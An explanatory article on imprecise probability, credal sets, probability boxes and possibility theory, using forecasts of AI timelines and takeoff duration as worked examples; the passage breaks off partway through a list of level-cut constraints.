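# Imprecise probability and possibility theory in forecasting under deep uncertainty

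## Why might one probability distribution misdescribe what a forecaster knows?

Imprecise probability describes uncertainty when the evidence does not single out one set of probabilities. It gives an event a range of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.5, instead of a single number, such as 0.3. Possibility theory, which is closely related, describes an unknown quantity with nested ranges. The forecaster has little confidence in a narrow range and more in the wider ones around it.

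Imprecise probability and possibility theory both have an obvious use in forecasts of advanced AI, where data are scarce. These forecasts often come from models that take inputs, such as the growth rate of computing power or the length of a stage of development, and return an output, such as the chance of a catastrophe by a certain date. Modellers usually describe each uncertain input by a probability distribution, a rule that spreads a total weight of 1 over the values the input could take. A distribution for a waiting time might put 0.2 on "under three years", 0.5 on "three to ten years" and 0.3 on anything longer. A computer then draws values from the distributions thousands of times, runs the model on each draw and counts the results. The output can be no better founded than the input distributions, even though it looks like a measured frequency.

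### Timelines and takeoff duration

A timeline is the time from now until a stated AI capability arrives. The forecaster has to name the capability because forecasts for different capabilities can differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

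Takeoff duration is the time from AI that can automate AI research to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff could be fast because automated researchers would help to build better ones, and laboratories could run a great many copies of them at once. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes a takeoff in which years of AI progress happen within months or less. Duration matters to estimates of risk because a fast takeoff would leave people little time to notice trouble and respond.

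Writers on AI takeoff measure different things. As Sarma and colleagues report, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the clock time from human-level to superintelligent AI, calling minutes to days "fast" and decades to centuries "slow". The AI researcher Paul Christiano called a takeoff slow if economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one year. Rapid progress inside a laboratory, before anyone deploys the results, could be fast by Bostrom's measure without any unusual change in the economy.

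An insurer can estimate a distribution for house fires by counting past fires, but artificial general intelligence is, in the words of Sarma and colleagues, "a one-time event that has not occurred", so no forecaster has a track record of predicting it. They also cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI's arrival, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

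Forecasters do have indirect evidence, such as trends in computing power, test scores and comparisons with earlier technologies, but it leaves large gaps. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the most detailed attempts at such a forecast, states that data support only some of its parameter values and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". These guesses can greatly change the forecast. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, built a simpler model with 8 parameters instead of 33. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives as one reason that a single parameter in the larger model could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially.

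### Randomness and ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) uses a six-sided die to separate two reasons for being unsure. Lohn considers what someone should expect of the next roll if she has seen only three of the faces, one with a star and two blank.

One of the six faces certainly has a star, so she can be sure of a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls the belief. Two faces certainly have no star, and the other four have one or might, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If someone asked her for "the probability", she might well answer 1/3, because one of the three faces she has seen has a star.

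The roll is random, but the markings on the three unseen faces are facts that she does not know. The true chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, depending on how many of the unseen faces have one, so her answer of 1/3 is correct only if exactly one does. Looking at those faces would close the gap between belief and plausibility, but the roll would still be random.

Risk analysts call randomness "aleatory" uncertainty and lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that began with about 370 publications, Kutej and Rass (2026) write that more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. They reserve the word "ignorance" for cases in which an analyst cannot name even a plausible range. Lohn uses the word more broadly, for lack of knowledge in general.

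She could also learn about the die by rolling it a thousand times. The frequency of stars would show which of the four chances is the true one, without her having to look at the unseen faces. Lohn points out that analysts of cyber intrusions are in a similar position, because intrusions are common enough for statistics. Existential risks from AI have no history of repeated events, and he concludes that ignorance is the dominant uncertainty there.

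*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) presents a mathematical model of takeoff in which uncertainty about how strongly research feeds on itself affects the wait much more than random variation does. With random variation alone, very long waits are exponentially rare. But if the strength of this feedback might lie arbitrarily close to the threshold below which no explosion occurs, the chance of waiting longer than a time t falls only in proportion to 1/t, and the expected wait is infinite, even assuming the explosion is certain to come.

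A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty lies behind it. Lohn takes the figure of 0.25 that a group of "concerned" forecasters gave for human extinction caused by AI by 2100. It could come from someone with a full body of evidence, who puts a weight of 0.25 on extinction and 0.75 against. It could also come from someone who puts 0.001 on extinction, 0.003 against and the remaining 0.996 on "I do not know", because the evidence for is again a quarter of all the evidence. The plausibility of extinction is 0.25 for the first person and 0.997 for the second. Lohn's conversion leaves the "do not know" weight out of the calculation, and that is a choice. An analyst who split it evenly between the two outcomes would turn the second person's weights into a probability of about 0.5. (Lohn also gives rules for combining such weights across experts, and different rules can give different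 answers.)

### Why equal weights do not express ignorance

A natural response is to treat all the unknown values as equally likely. If each unseen face of the die is as likely to have a star as not, the chance of rolling a star is 1/6 plus half of 3/6, which is 5/12, or about 0.42. This differs from the previous answer, although the evidence is the same.

With a quantity such as takeoff duration, the trouble goes deeper. Suppose a forecaster knows only that the duration will lie between 1 and 10 years. She gives equal probability to equal stretches of time, which makes her distribution uniform. Takeoffs of under 2 years fill one year of a nine-year range:

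P(under 2 years) = (2 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

A colleague with exactly the same knowledge prefers to think about speed, which is 1 divided by duration. A ten-year takeoff has a speed of 0.1 per year and a one-year takeoff a speed of 1. He too treats all values as equally likely. A takeoff of under 2 years has a speed above 0.5:

P(under 2 years) = (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56

Suppose two forecasters know only that a takeoff will last between 1 and 10 years. She spreads her probability evenly over the duration, and he spreads his evenly over the speed, defined as 1 divided by the duration. Durations between 1 and 2 years occupy a ninth of the duration scale but five ninths of the speed scale, so he gives a fast takeoff five times the probability she does, even though they have the same information and neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

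There is no neutral scale either. Modellers often use a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to equal ratios, so a duration between 1 and 2 years is as likely as one between 5 and 10. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* uses log-uniform distributions for the parameters of a takeoff model. A log-uniform distribution for the duration itself would give the following results, shown beside the other two.

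| Equal probability for equal steps in | Chance of under 2 years | Chance of over 5 years | Median duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.11 | 0.56 | 5.5 years |
| Speed | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.8 years |
| Logarithm of duration | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.2 years |

The log-uniform choice has the advantage of giving the same answer whether the forecaster starts from duration or from speed, but some other reasonable scales give different answers. If she thinks any takeoff needs at least six months and applies the log-uniform rule to the time beyond that, the chance that takeoff lasts under 2 years rises from 0.30 to 0.37.

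A government that would start emergency preparations at a one-in-four chance would act on two rows of the table and wait on the third. Yet all these distributions fit what the forecaster knows, which is "between 1 and 10 years". The difference between 0.11 and 0.56 comes entirely from the choice of scale. Lohn complains more generally that distributions enforce a structure "that is rarely justified", and gives the uniform and the bell-shaped Gaussian as examples.

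### Deep uncertainty

Policy analysts call situations of this sort deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that connects causes to outcomes, the probabilities of the model's inputs, or how to value the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses almost the same definition.

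Forecasts of AI risk meet every condition for deep uncertainty because people disagree about models, probabilities and values. Some researchers expect takeoff to be a continuous acceleration over years, others expect a feedback loop that finishes within months, and others expect shortages of hardware, data or ideas to hold back progress for a decade or more. The duration example shows how probabilities can differ too. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still weigh security against innovation differently. Imprecise probability deals most directly with the disagreement over probabilities. It can also represent several rival models at once, but it can't resolve disagreements about values.

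### The case for one distribution

Many forecasters would keep the single distribution, and they have good reasons. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses a person's degree of confidence, so a forecaster can assign one without a record of repeated cases. A single distribution can also be so wide that it would be hard to call overconfident. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The project also argues that an explicit model lets other people see which assumptions drive a forecast and dispute them, which is harder when the forecast exists only in someone's head.

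A distribution can also change with the evidence. Within a year the project had shortened its timelines, and in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued against its view that AI able to automate all AI research, a harder milestone than automated coding, would more likely than not arrive in 2027. Bayesians expect forecasts to change with new evidence, but a change that large suggests that the evidence had only loosely constrained the earlier figures.

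A single distribution supports decisions directly. If a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 in a fast takeoff, it is worth buying whenever the chance of a fast takeoff exceeds 0.05. A forecast of 0.11 is therefore enough to decide, but a forecast of "between 0.01 and 0.5" includes values on both sides of the threshold, so the decision-maker still needs some other way to choose.

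Another argument is based on betting. If a person would be equally willing to buy or sell, for £30, a ticket that pays £100 if takeoff lasts under two years, she treats the probability as 0.3, even if she says she doesn't know it. Her prices also have to be consistent. Suppose she thinks £60 is a fair price for this ticket and also for one that pays £100 if takeoff lasts two years or more. Someone can sell her both for £120, and she is certain to lose £20 because only one will pay.

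The argument assumes that a person would buy or sell a bet at the same price. Someone betting on Lohn's die could instead pay up to about £17 for a ticket worth £100 if a star comes up, sell one for no less than about £67, and decline to trade at any price in between. Nobody could then trap her in a certain loss. Bayesians reply that people cannot always decline, since a ministry that postpones its decision about AI has still made a decision. This is a serious point, but a forced choice does not reveal an exact probability. If the ministry buys the precaution, it acts as if the chance were above 0.05, but it would have done the same at 0.06 or 0.6. Finding an exact figure would take a long series of ever finer choices, and towards the end the ministry might well be answering at random.

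Bayesians can also assign second-order probabilities to the rival distributions, but averaging the distributions with those weights produces a single distribution again. Ranges have drawbacks too. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility, like probabilities, are attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

Widening a distribution does not settle the dispute, because even a very wide one assigns an exact probability to every range of outcomes. Lifland's puts exactly 40% on the years between mid-2032 and 2085, and an exact figure on each year in between. He may have no evidence for most of those figures, but that may not matter if the conclusion would be the same without them. Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a much more robust signal than specific timeline predictions, so a modeller might keep a distribution for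 the growth of computing power (a precise input), use only a range for takeoff duration (an imprecise input), and run the model again to see which conclusions about risk remain.

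## How do sets of probability distributions express a forecast?

A forecaster who has no good reason to choose between several distributions can keep them all. A credal set is the set of all probability distributions compatible with what she knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member has one complete distribution. The forecaster commits only to what all the members agree on.

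The three takeoff distributions that are even over duration, speed and the logarithm of duration make a small committee. They give a takeoff of under 2 years probabilities of 0.11, 0.56 and 0.30. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest value that any distribution p in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

lower P(A) = minimum of p(A) over all p in the set

upper P(A) = maximum of p(A) over all p in the set

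Here they are 0.11 and 0.56. The member who thinks an event most likely also thinks its opposite least likely, so each bound fixes another:

upper P(A) = 1 − lower P(not A)

A takeoff of 2 years or more therefore has a lower probability of 1 − 0.56, or 0.44. The lower probabilities of the event and its opposite add up to about 0.56. The encyclopedia's article treats the shortfall, about 0.44, as the degree to which the evidence is uninformative about the question. The shortfall is always zero for a single distribution.

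Expectations work in the same way. If f is a quantity that depends on the outcome ω, such as a duration or a cost, each member has its own expected value for f, and the bounds are the extremes:

lower E(f) = minimum over p of the sum of p(ω) × f(ω) over all outcomes

upper E(f) = maximum over p of the same sum

The expected length of takeoff is 5.5, 2.6 and 3.9 years under the three members of the set, so the lower expectation is 2.6 years and the upper is 5.5. A probability is the expected value of a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so the earlier formulas are special cases of these.

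Adding weighted averages of the three distributions to the set would change none of these bounds, because an average lies between the extremes. Adding other distributions could change them a great deal. A forecaster who knows only that the takeoff will last between 1 and 10 years has no reason to stop at three distributions. If she includes every distribution on that range, a takeoff of under 2 years has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, and the expected duration could be anything from 1 to 10 years. Statisticians call such a set vacuous. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) points out that statisticians very often assume they have no prior information, and that no ordinary probability can represent this assumption. A credal set can represent it easily, but a forecast becomes informative only when the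 forecaster can justify leaving some distributions out.

Precise judgments can produce a credal set too. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to some AI capability arriving by 2035 and 0.7 to a fast takeoff, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability of both is at least 0.6 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.3, because the events must overlap by that much, and at most 0.6, the smaller of the two probabilities. Multiplying them to get 0.42 would assume that the events are independent, which she has no evidence for.

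### Bounds as betting prices

Peter Walley, the statistician whose 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* gave the field its name, interpreted the bounds as prices. The lower expectation of a gamble is the highest price at which someone would buy it, and the upper expectation is the lowest price at which she would sell it. The bettor on Lohn's die, who would pay at most £17 for a £100 ticket and sell it for no less than £67, has a lower probability of about 0.17 and an upper one of about 0.67.

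Bruno de Finetti derived the ordinary rules of probability from betting prices by assuming that people buy and sell at the same price. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formal *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and Walley's theory replaces it with two conditions.

Walley requires at minimum that a person avoid sure loss, meaning that no combination of bets she accepts is certain to lose money. Suppose she would pay £60 for a ticket worth £100 if an event happens, and £60 for another worth £100 if it doesn't. Buying both would lose her £20 either way. Her prices imply a lower probability of 0.6 for each outcome, but the two probabilities must sum to 1, so no distribution satisfies both bounds. Prices avoid sure loss exactly when at least one distribution satisfies all the bounds they imply.

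Coherence is stricter. It requires each price to take account of what her other prices imply. Suppose she would pay £20 for a ticket that pays £100 if a capability arrives by 2030, and £15 for one that pays £100 if it arrives from 2031 to 2035, but says that she would pay at most £30 for a £100 ticket on arrival by 2035. Nobody can trap her in a certain loss. But the two separate tickets together pay exactly what the combined one does, and she would buy them for £35, so £30 understates what she is willing to pay. In general, a coherent lower expectation satisfies three rules:

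lower E(f) is at least the worst possible payout of f

lower E(f + g) is at least lower E(f) + lower E(g)

lower E(k × f) = k × lower E(f), for any positive number k

A theorem in the supplement shows that a person's buying prices are coherent if and only if they are the minimum expected values over some set of probability distributions. Anyone with coherent prices therefore bets as if she had a credal set, even if she has never heard of one. We may not be able to tell from her prices which set it is, since different sets can have the same minimum expected values.

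### Probability boxes

Forecasts of arrival dates often take the form of a cumulative curve, which gives the chance that a capability will have arrived by each date. A probability box, or p-box, puts a lower and an upper bound on that curve. For example, a forecaster might give AI able to automate AI research a chance of between 0.2 and 0.5 of arriving by the end of 2030, and between 0.4 and 0.8 of arriving by the end of 2035.

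| Arrival by the end of | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2035 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A cumulative curve cannot fall, so these figures also constrain the dates in between. For example, the chance by the end of 2032 is between 0.2 and 0.8. The box allows a median date in 2030 or one after 2035.

The chance of arrival from 2031 to 2035 is the rise in the curve between the two dates:

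P(2031 to 2035) = P(by 2035) − P(by 2030)

The rise is greatest when the curve starts as low and ends as high as it can, which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The smallest possible rise is 0, which occurs if the curve is at 0.45 on both dates. Subtracting the highest start from the lowest end would give 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, but a probability cannot be negative. The chance of arrival in those five years therefore lies between 0 and 0.6.

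Subtracting the low figures from each other and the high figures from each other gives a range of 0.2 to 0.3, which is much too narrow because this method uses only two of the curves that fit in the box.

A p-box is much easier to store and calculate with than a large set of distributions because it consists of only two curves, but it leaves out some kinds of knowledge. If the forecaster also learned that the chance of arrival from 2031 to 2035 was at least 0.1, she could discard the curve that stays at 0.45. But the bounds for 2030 and 2035 would not change, so the table would not show what she had learned.

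*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collects other methods for building a box from data or theoretical knowledge. A modeller may draw the outer edges around several candidate distributions. The three takeoff distributions put the chance of a duration of up to 5 years between 0.44 and 0.89. Or she may know only the mean. If the mean wait is 10 years and a wait cannot be negative, the chance of waiting 40 years or more is at most 10/40, or 0.25, whatever the shape of the distribution.

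### Learning from evidence

When evidence arrives, the usual rule is to update every distribution in the set separately. For an event A and evidence E, each member moves to

p(A given E) = p(A and E) / p(E)

Any distribution in the set that assigned the evidence a probability of zero is removed. The new lower and upper probabilities are the lowest and highest values among the distributions that remain.

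Suppose the three-member committee on takeoff receives evidence that is three times as likely if takeoff lasts under 2 years as if it lasts longer. The members' probabilities rise from 0.11, 0.30 and 0.56 to 0.27, 0.56 and 0.79, and the interval becomes slightly wider even though all three have increased. Four more independent pieces of evidence of the same strength would bring all three above 0.96.

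Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model applies this rule to repeated trials. He introduced it in *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) for cases where there is no prior information. Each member of the set starts with some expected chance t that the event will occur on the next trial, and gives this starting view as much weight as s trials. After n events in N trials, the member's expected chance is

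(n + s × t) / (N + s)

The set contains every t between 0 and 1, so the bounds are

lower P = n / (N + s)

upper P = (n + s) / (N + s)

Before any trials, the lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1. Suppose engineers test a safety mechanism 10 times under the same conditions and it never fails. With s = 2, the chance of failure on the next test lies between 0 (0/12) and about 0.17 (2/12). After 100 tests without a failure, the upper bound would be about 0.02.

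The model avoids one of the problems with equal weights, which is that the forecast depends on how the possible outcomes are listed. In an example from Walley's paper, one of six marbles drawn from a bag was red. R-universe, a catalogue of statistical software, reproduces the example. With s = 2, the chance that the next marble is red lies between 0.125 and 0.375, however the colours are listed. A uniform starting distribution would give 0.20 if the list had four colours, but 0.25 if it had only "red" and "not red".

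The choice of s is harder to defend. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggested fixing it between 1 and 2. With s = 1, the upper bound after 10 tests without failure would be 0.09 instead of 0.17.

For rare events, even s = 2 may be too low. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, considered a system with four redundant components. Of 36 failures, 35 had affected one component and one had affected two. With s = 2, these data lowered the upper probability that a failure would affect exactly three components from 0.015 to below 0.001. They judged that the model was learning much too fast from the absence of such failures, and let s range from 1 to 10, which gave an upper bound of 0.003.

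They also suggested choosing the highest value of s by asking an expert how many uneventful observations it would take to halve her upper probability. An engineer who answered "ten" about the safety mechanism would have s = 10 and an upper bound of 0.5 after the 10 tests. The figure of 0.17 therefore depends on a judgment about s that can't be derived from the tests. The model is also of little use for a one-time event that has never had a trial, such as takeoff, because N is 0 and the interval remains 0 to 1.

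### Dilation

Updating every distribution in the set can also turn a precise probability into a vacuous one. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a coin whose chance of heads, b, could be anything from 0 to 1. A forecaster sees neither result, but a reliable witness tells her that the coins matched. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is b, so her probability for it changes from exactly 1/2 to anything from 0 to 1.

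The coins match if both land heads, which has a chance of 0.5 × b, or both land tails, which has a chance of 0.5 × (1 − b). For each value of b,

P(fair coin heads, given a match) = 0.5b / (0.5b + 0.5(1 − b)) = b

Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, her probability for the fair coin widens from exactly 0.5 to the interval from 0 to 1. If the witness had said that the coins differed, her probability would have been 1 − b, which covers the same interval. She knows before she asks that either answer will leave her with no usable opinion about a coin she knows to be fair. This widening is called dilation.

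The philosopher Roger White argued in 2010, using a similar puzzle, that dilation counts against imprecise probabilities. News of a coin she knows nothing about seems irrelevant to the fair coin. And if she is certain that her probability will be 0 to 1 tomorrow, it is odd for it to be 0.5 today. In practice, someone who fears dilation might also prefer not to ask the witness, whereas a Bayesian with a single distribution never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding.

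Defenders reply that the news is irrelevant only if b is exactly 0.5. A match is strong evidence that the fair coin landed heads if the other coin nearly always lands heads, and strong evidence that it landed tails if the other coin nearly always lands tails. A forecaster who does not know b does not know which outcome a match supports. Bayesians with different precise views of b would all start with a probability of 0.5 that the fair coin landed heads and disagree after hearing the witness, and nobody would accuse any of them of a mistake.

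The interval also omits part of what she has learned. If she later discovers that b is 0.9, her probability for heads becomes 0.9 after a match but 0.1 after a mismatch. So the two reports leave her with different credal sets, even though both sets give the fair coin the same interval. This makes the objection that her view today should equal her view tomorrow much weaker, because her view tomorrow depends on which report she receives.

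This is a good reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it still leaves a problem for someone who has to bet on the fair coin. Bradley and Steele examine whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on which sets are reasonable, could avoid it in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*. Restricting the set would help in this case, because if she knew that b was between 0.4 and 0.6, her probability would dilate only to that range. Dilation also shows that the width of an interval is an unreliable measure of how little evidence someone has, since hers widened after she received a true report.

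### Inertia

A vacuous set can have the opposite problem and fail to respond to evidence. Suppose a forecaster's set includes every prior probability between 0 and 1 for a hypothesis, and she finds evidence that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. A prior of 0.5 rises to 0.999, but a prior of 0.00001 rises only to about 0.01. However strong the evidence, the set contains priors so close to 0 that they stay near 0 after updating, so the interval remains 0 to 1.

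The imprecise Dirichlet model's interval also starts at 0 to 1, but it narrows as data arrive because s limits how strongly each distribution in the set resists new evidence. If the set also included distributions with s = 1,000,000, one that started at 0.9 would still be at about 0.9 after 10 trials without an event, and inertia would return.

Walley accepted that a vacuous starting point leads to a vacuous conclusion, and recommended near-vacuous sets instead. Susanna Rinard argues that a vacuous set is never a legitimate state of belief. Others would change the updating rule so that it discards distributions that gave the evidence an extremely low probability. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* treats the problem as general to the view that a credal set should contain every distribution compatible with the evidence. Bradley's *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*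 (2022) replies that this inertia does not arise for a large class of imprecise probabilities.

Some sets of probability distributions do allow a forecaster to learn from evidence, as the imprecise Dirichlet model shows. The model excludes prior distributions that evidence would change too slowly. But if the evidence does not determine where to set that limit, a forecaster who uses the model has added an assumption, which she must justify to meet Vallinder's challenge.

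Even with this limit, indirect evidence may fail to narrow the set. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) proves that, for some nearly vacuous sets, predictions about a variable that nobody observes directly stay as imprecise after the data as they were before. For example, suppose a detector sometimes gives false alarms. Under a distribution in the set that makes the event almost impossible, every alarm can be explained as an error. Evidence about takeoff is mostly indirect, so forecasters cannot count on data alone to narrow a nearly vacuous set.

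### A probability for each distribution

Many Bayesians would say that the set is unfinished. If the forecaster is unsure which distribution is right, she can give each one a weight, w(p), that expresses how likely it is to be the right one. The weighted average is then an ordinary probability:

P(A) = sum of w(p) × p(A) over all p in the set

With equal weights on the three takeoff distributions, the chance of a takeoff lasting under 2 years is 0.32. The weighting replaces the set with a single distribution, so dilation and inertia no longer occur.

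The method works well when there is evidence for the weights, such as a record of how often each kind of model has predicted correctly. Without such evidence, the forecaster lacks the information that the method requires. A weight of 0.8 on the distribution that is even over duration, with 0.1 on each of the others, would give 0.17, while moving the 0.8 to the one that is even over speed would give 0.49. If she chooses equal weights because she knows no better, she repeats the step that caused the trouble with duration and speed, but with distributions instead of values.

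Averaging can also erase a difference that matters to people. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No single distribution can explain both preferences if people maximise their expected winnings, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse. In a credal set, red has a probability of exactly 1/3 and blue has anything from 0 to 2/3, so someone who dislikes unknown odds has a reason for both choices. Averaging the set with equal weights gives blue a probability of 1/3 too, which removes the difference between red and blue.

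The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that a Bayesian who kept the weights but used them for something other than an average would depart from the orthodox theory as much as one who used a set of distributions.

### Are the edges of a set just as arbitrary?

In 2025 Anthony DiGiovanni argued against precise best guesses on the basis of what a forecaster has reason to believe. Philosophers had made similar arguments decades earlier. Isaac Levi wrote in 1985 that someone may see quite clearly that any exact probability would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the evidence, a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's historical *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. Mark Kaplan complained in 1983 that a person who has to name a probability may say 0.8 without any reason for choosing that number. On this view, a forecaster with better evidence could reasonably have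 a precise probability, but thinking more carefully about poor evidence will not produce one.

Critics answer that the set's bounds are arbitrary too. If the evidence doesn't favour 0.30 over 0.31, they argue, it doesn't favour a lower bound of 0.20 over 0.19 either, so the forecaster has replaced one arbitrary number with two. If she is unsure about the bounds, she could use a set of sets, but that would also have bounds. The philosopher Jon Williamson concludes that it is best to stop at a single probability.

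Some bounds come from evidence. The bounds of 1/6 and 4/6 for Lohn's die follow from the faces the bettor has seen. The 0.2 and 0.5 in the p-box have no such basis, and neither would most bounds on a date for advanced AI. In these cases, the objection that a set does not remove arbitrary choices is right.

Defenders of sets can still reply that a set commits the forecaster to less. Someone with a probability of 0.30 must prefer a lottery ticket with a 0.31 chance of the same prize to a bet on the event. An interval from 0.2 to 0.5 requires no such preference for any lottery between those figures, so the forecaster has to justify an exact cutoff only near the two ends. Lyon (2017) interprets credal sets as models of vague degrees of confidence, so a sharp edge can be a simplification in the model and need not match anything sharp in the forecaster's mind. *The Dispositional Account of Credence*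 goes further and represents belief by a set of sets, on the ground that this matches how people are disposed to choose.

In practice, the modeller can vary the bounds and see whether the decision changes. For the precaution with a threshold of 0.05, moving the lower bound from 0.11 to 0.08 makes no difference, but moving it from 0.06 to 0.04 matters a great deal because it crosses the threshold. She could also state several ranges instead of one, each with its own degree of confidence, by using a possibility distribution, which is itself a special kind of credal set.

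## How does a possibility distribution express a forecast?

A possibility distribution assigns a degree from 0 to 1 to each value that an unknown quantity might take. Degree 0 means that the forecaster rules the value out, and degree 1 means that it would not surprise her at all. Several values can have degree 1, because the degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. A forecaster who knew nothing about takeoff duration would give degree 1 to every duration.

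The economist G. L. S. Shackle developed a version of this idea in the 1940s. He described expectations by "potential surprise", a scale that runs the other way, with 0 for an outcome that would cause no surprise. Derbyshire (2026) explains in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* that anyone who uses probabilities must divide them among a complete list of outcomes. An entrepreneur launching a product cannot list everything her competitors might do in reply. She can add "something else" to the list, but she has no basis for choosing its probability. If she reserves too little, she must take probability away from the listed outcomes as new ones come to light. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, so she can add an outcome without changing the degrees she gave the others.

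In *Fuzzy sets as a basis for a theory of possibility*, Zadeh (1978) started from language, treating vague words such as "young" as loose limits on a quantity, and called some of his definitions provisional. Dubois and Prade (2015) survey later work in *Practical Methods for Constructing Possibility Distributions*, including a version in which a degree of possibility is an upper limit on a probability. This version suits forecasting best because it connects degrees of possibility to credal sets.

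The possibility of an event is the highest degree among the values in it. It obeys three rules:

possibility(no outcome at all) = 0

possibility(any outcome at all) = 1

possibility(A or B) = the larger of possibility(A) and possibility(B)

The necessity of an event measures how far the forecaster has ruled out its opposite:

necessity(A) = 1 − possibility(not A)

Under these rules, potential surprise solves only part of the entrepreneur's problem. If an outcome nobody has thought of would not be surprising at all, "something else" has possibility 1, and any event made up only of listed outcomes has necessity 0. She can be more certain of the listed outcomes only by declaring the unlisted ones surprising to some degree, and she has no better basis for choosing that degree than for choosing a probability.

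### A judgment about takeoff

Suppose a forecaster is at least 50% sure that takeoff will last 1 to 2 years, at least 80% sure that it will last 0.5 to 4 years, and certain that it will last 0.1 to 10 years. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations*, a 2008 paper on how the main kinds of imprecise probability are related, recommends nested ranges like these for modeling expert opinion about a poorly known quantity.

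A takeoff of 3 years lies outside the first range. The forecaster is at least 50% sure of that range, which leaves at most 0.5 for everything outside it, so 3 years has degree 0.5. A takeoff of 7 years also lies outside the second range, so its degree is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. In general, a value's degree is 1 minus her confidence in the widest range that excludes it. Durations between 1 and 2 years have degree 1 because all her ranges include them.

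| Takeoff duration | Degree of possibility |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 year, or 2 to 4 years | 0.5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 years, or 4 to 10 years | 0.2 |
| Anything shorter or longer | 0 |

Durations under one year have degree 0.2 or 0.5, so a takeoff of under one year has possibility 0.5, the larger of the two. A takeoff of one year or more has possibility 1, so the necessity of a takeoff of under one year is 1 − 1 = 0, and its probability lies between 0 and 0.5. A takeoff of at most 4 years has possibility 1. Its necessity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because a longer takeoff has possibility 0.2, so its probability is at least 0.8.

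A takeoff of over 2 years also has possibility 0.5, and so does "under 1 year or over 2 years". The combined possibility is 0.5 rather than the sum, 1, because the forecaster's judgment leaves a probability of at most 0.5 for all durations outside the range from 1 to 2 years. Either the short takeoffs or the long ones could have all of that 0.5, but they could not both have all of it at once.

The theory restricts the intervals that a forecaster can state. Either an event or its opposite must have possibility 1, so every interval starts at 0 or ends at 1. She can state "between 0 and 0.5" or "at least 0.8", but not "between 0.2 and 0.5", which a p-box can express. A possibility distribution is therefore a poor choice for someone with solid evidence both for and against an event.

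Possibility avoids the problem of choosing between duration and speed. *Asymptotic efficiency of inferential models and a possibilistic Bernstein–von Mises theorem*, a 2024 paper in mathematical statistics, contrasts probability, which comes from integrating a density, with possibility, which comes from finding a maximum. Switching from duration to speed changes the width of a range, but not the highest degree of possibility within it. The two forecasters who knew only "between 1 and 10 years" would therefore agree that a takeoff of under 2 years has possibility 1 and necessity 0.

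### Which probability distributions fit the judgment?

The forecaster's credal set contains every probability distribution that gives no event more than its possibility. Nobody could check every event separately, but level cuts provide a shortcut. The level cut at α is the set of values whose degree is above α. A distribution belongs to the credal set exactly when it gives each level cut a probability of at least 1 − α, a standard result that *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) restates. The takeoff judgment has three different cuts:

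P(1 to 2 years) ≥ 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

P(0.5 to 4 years) ≥ 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

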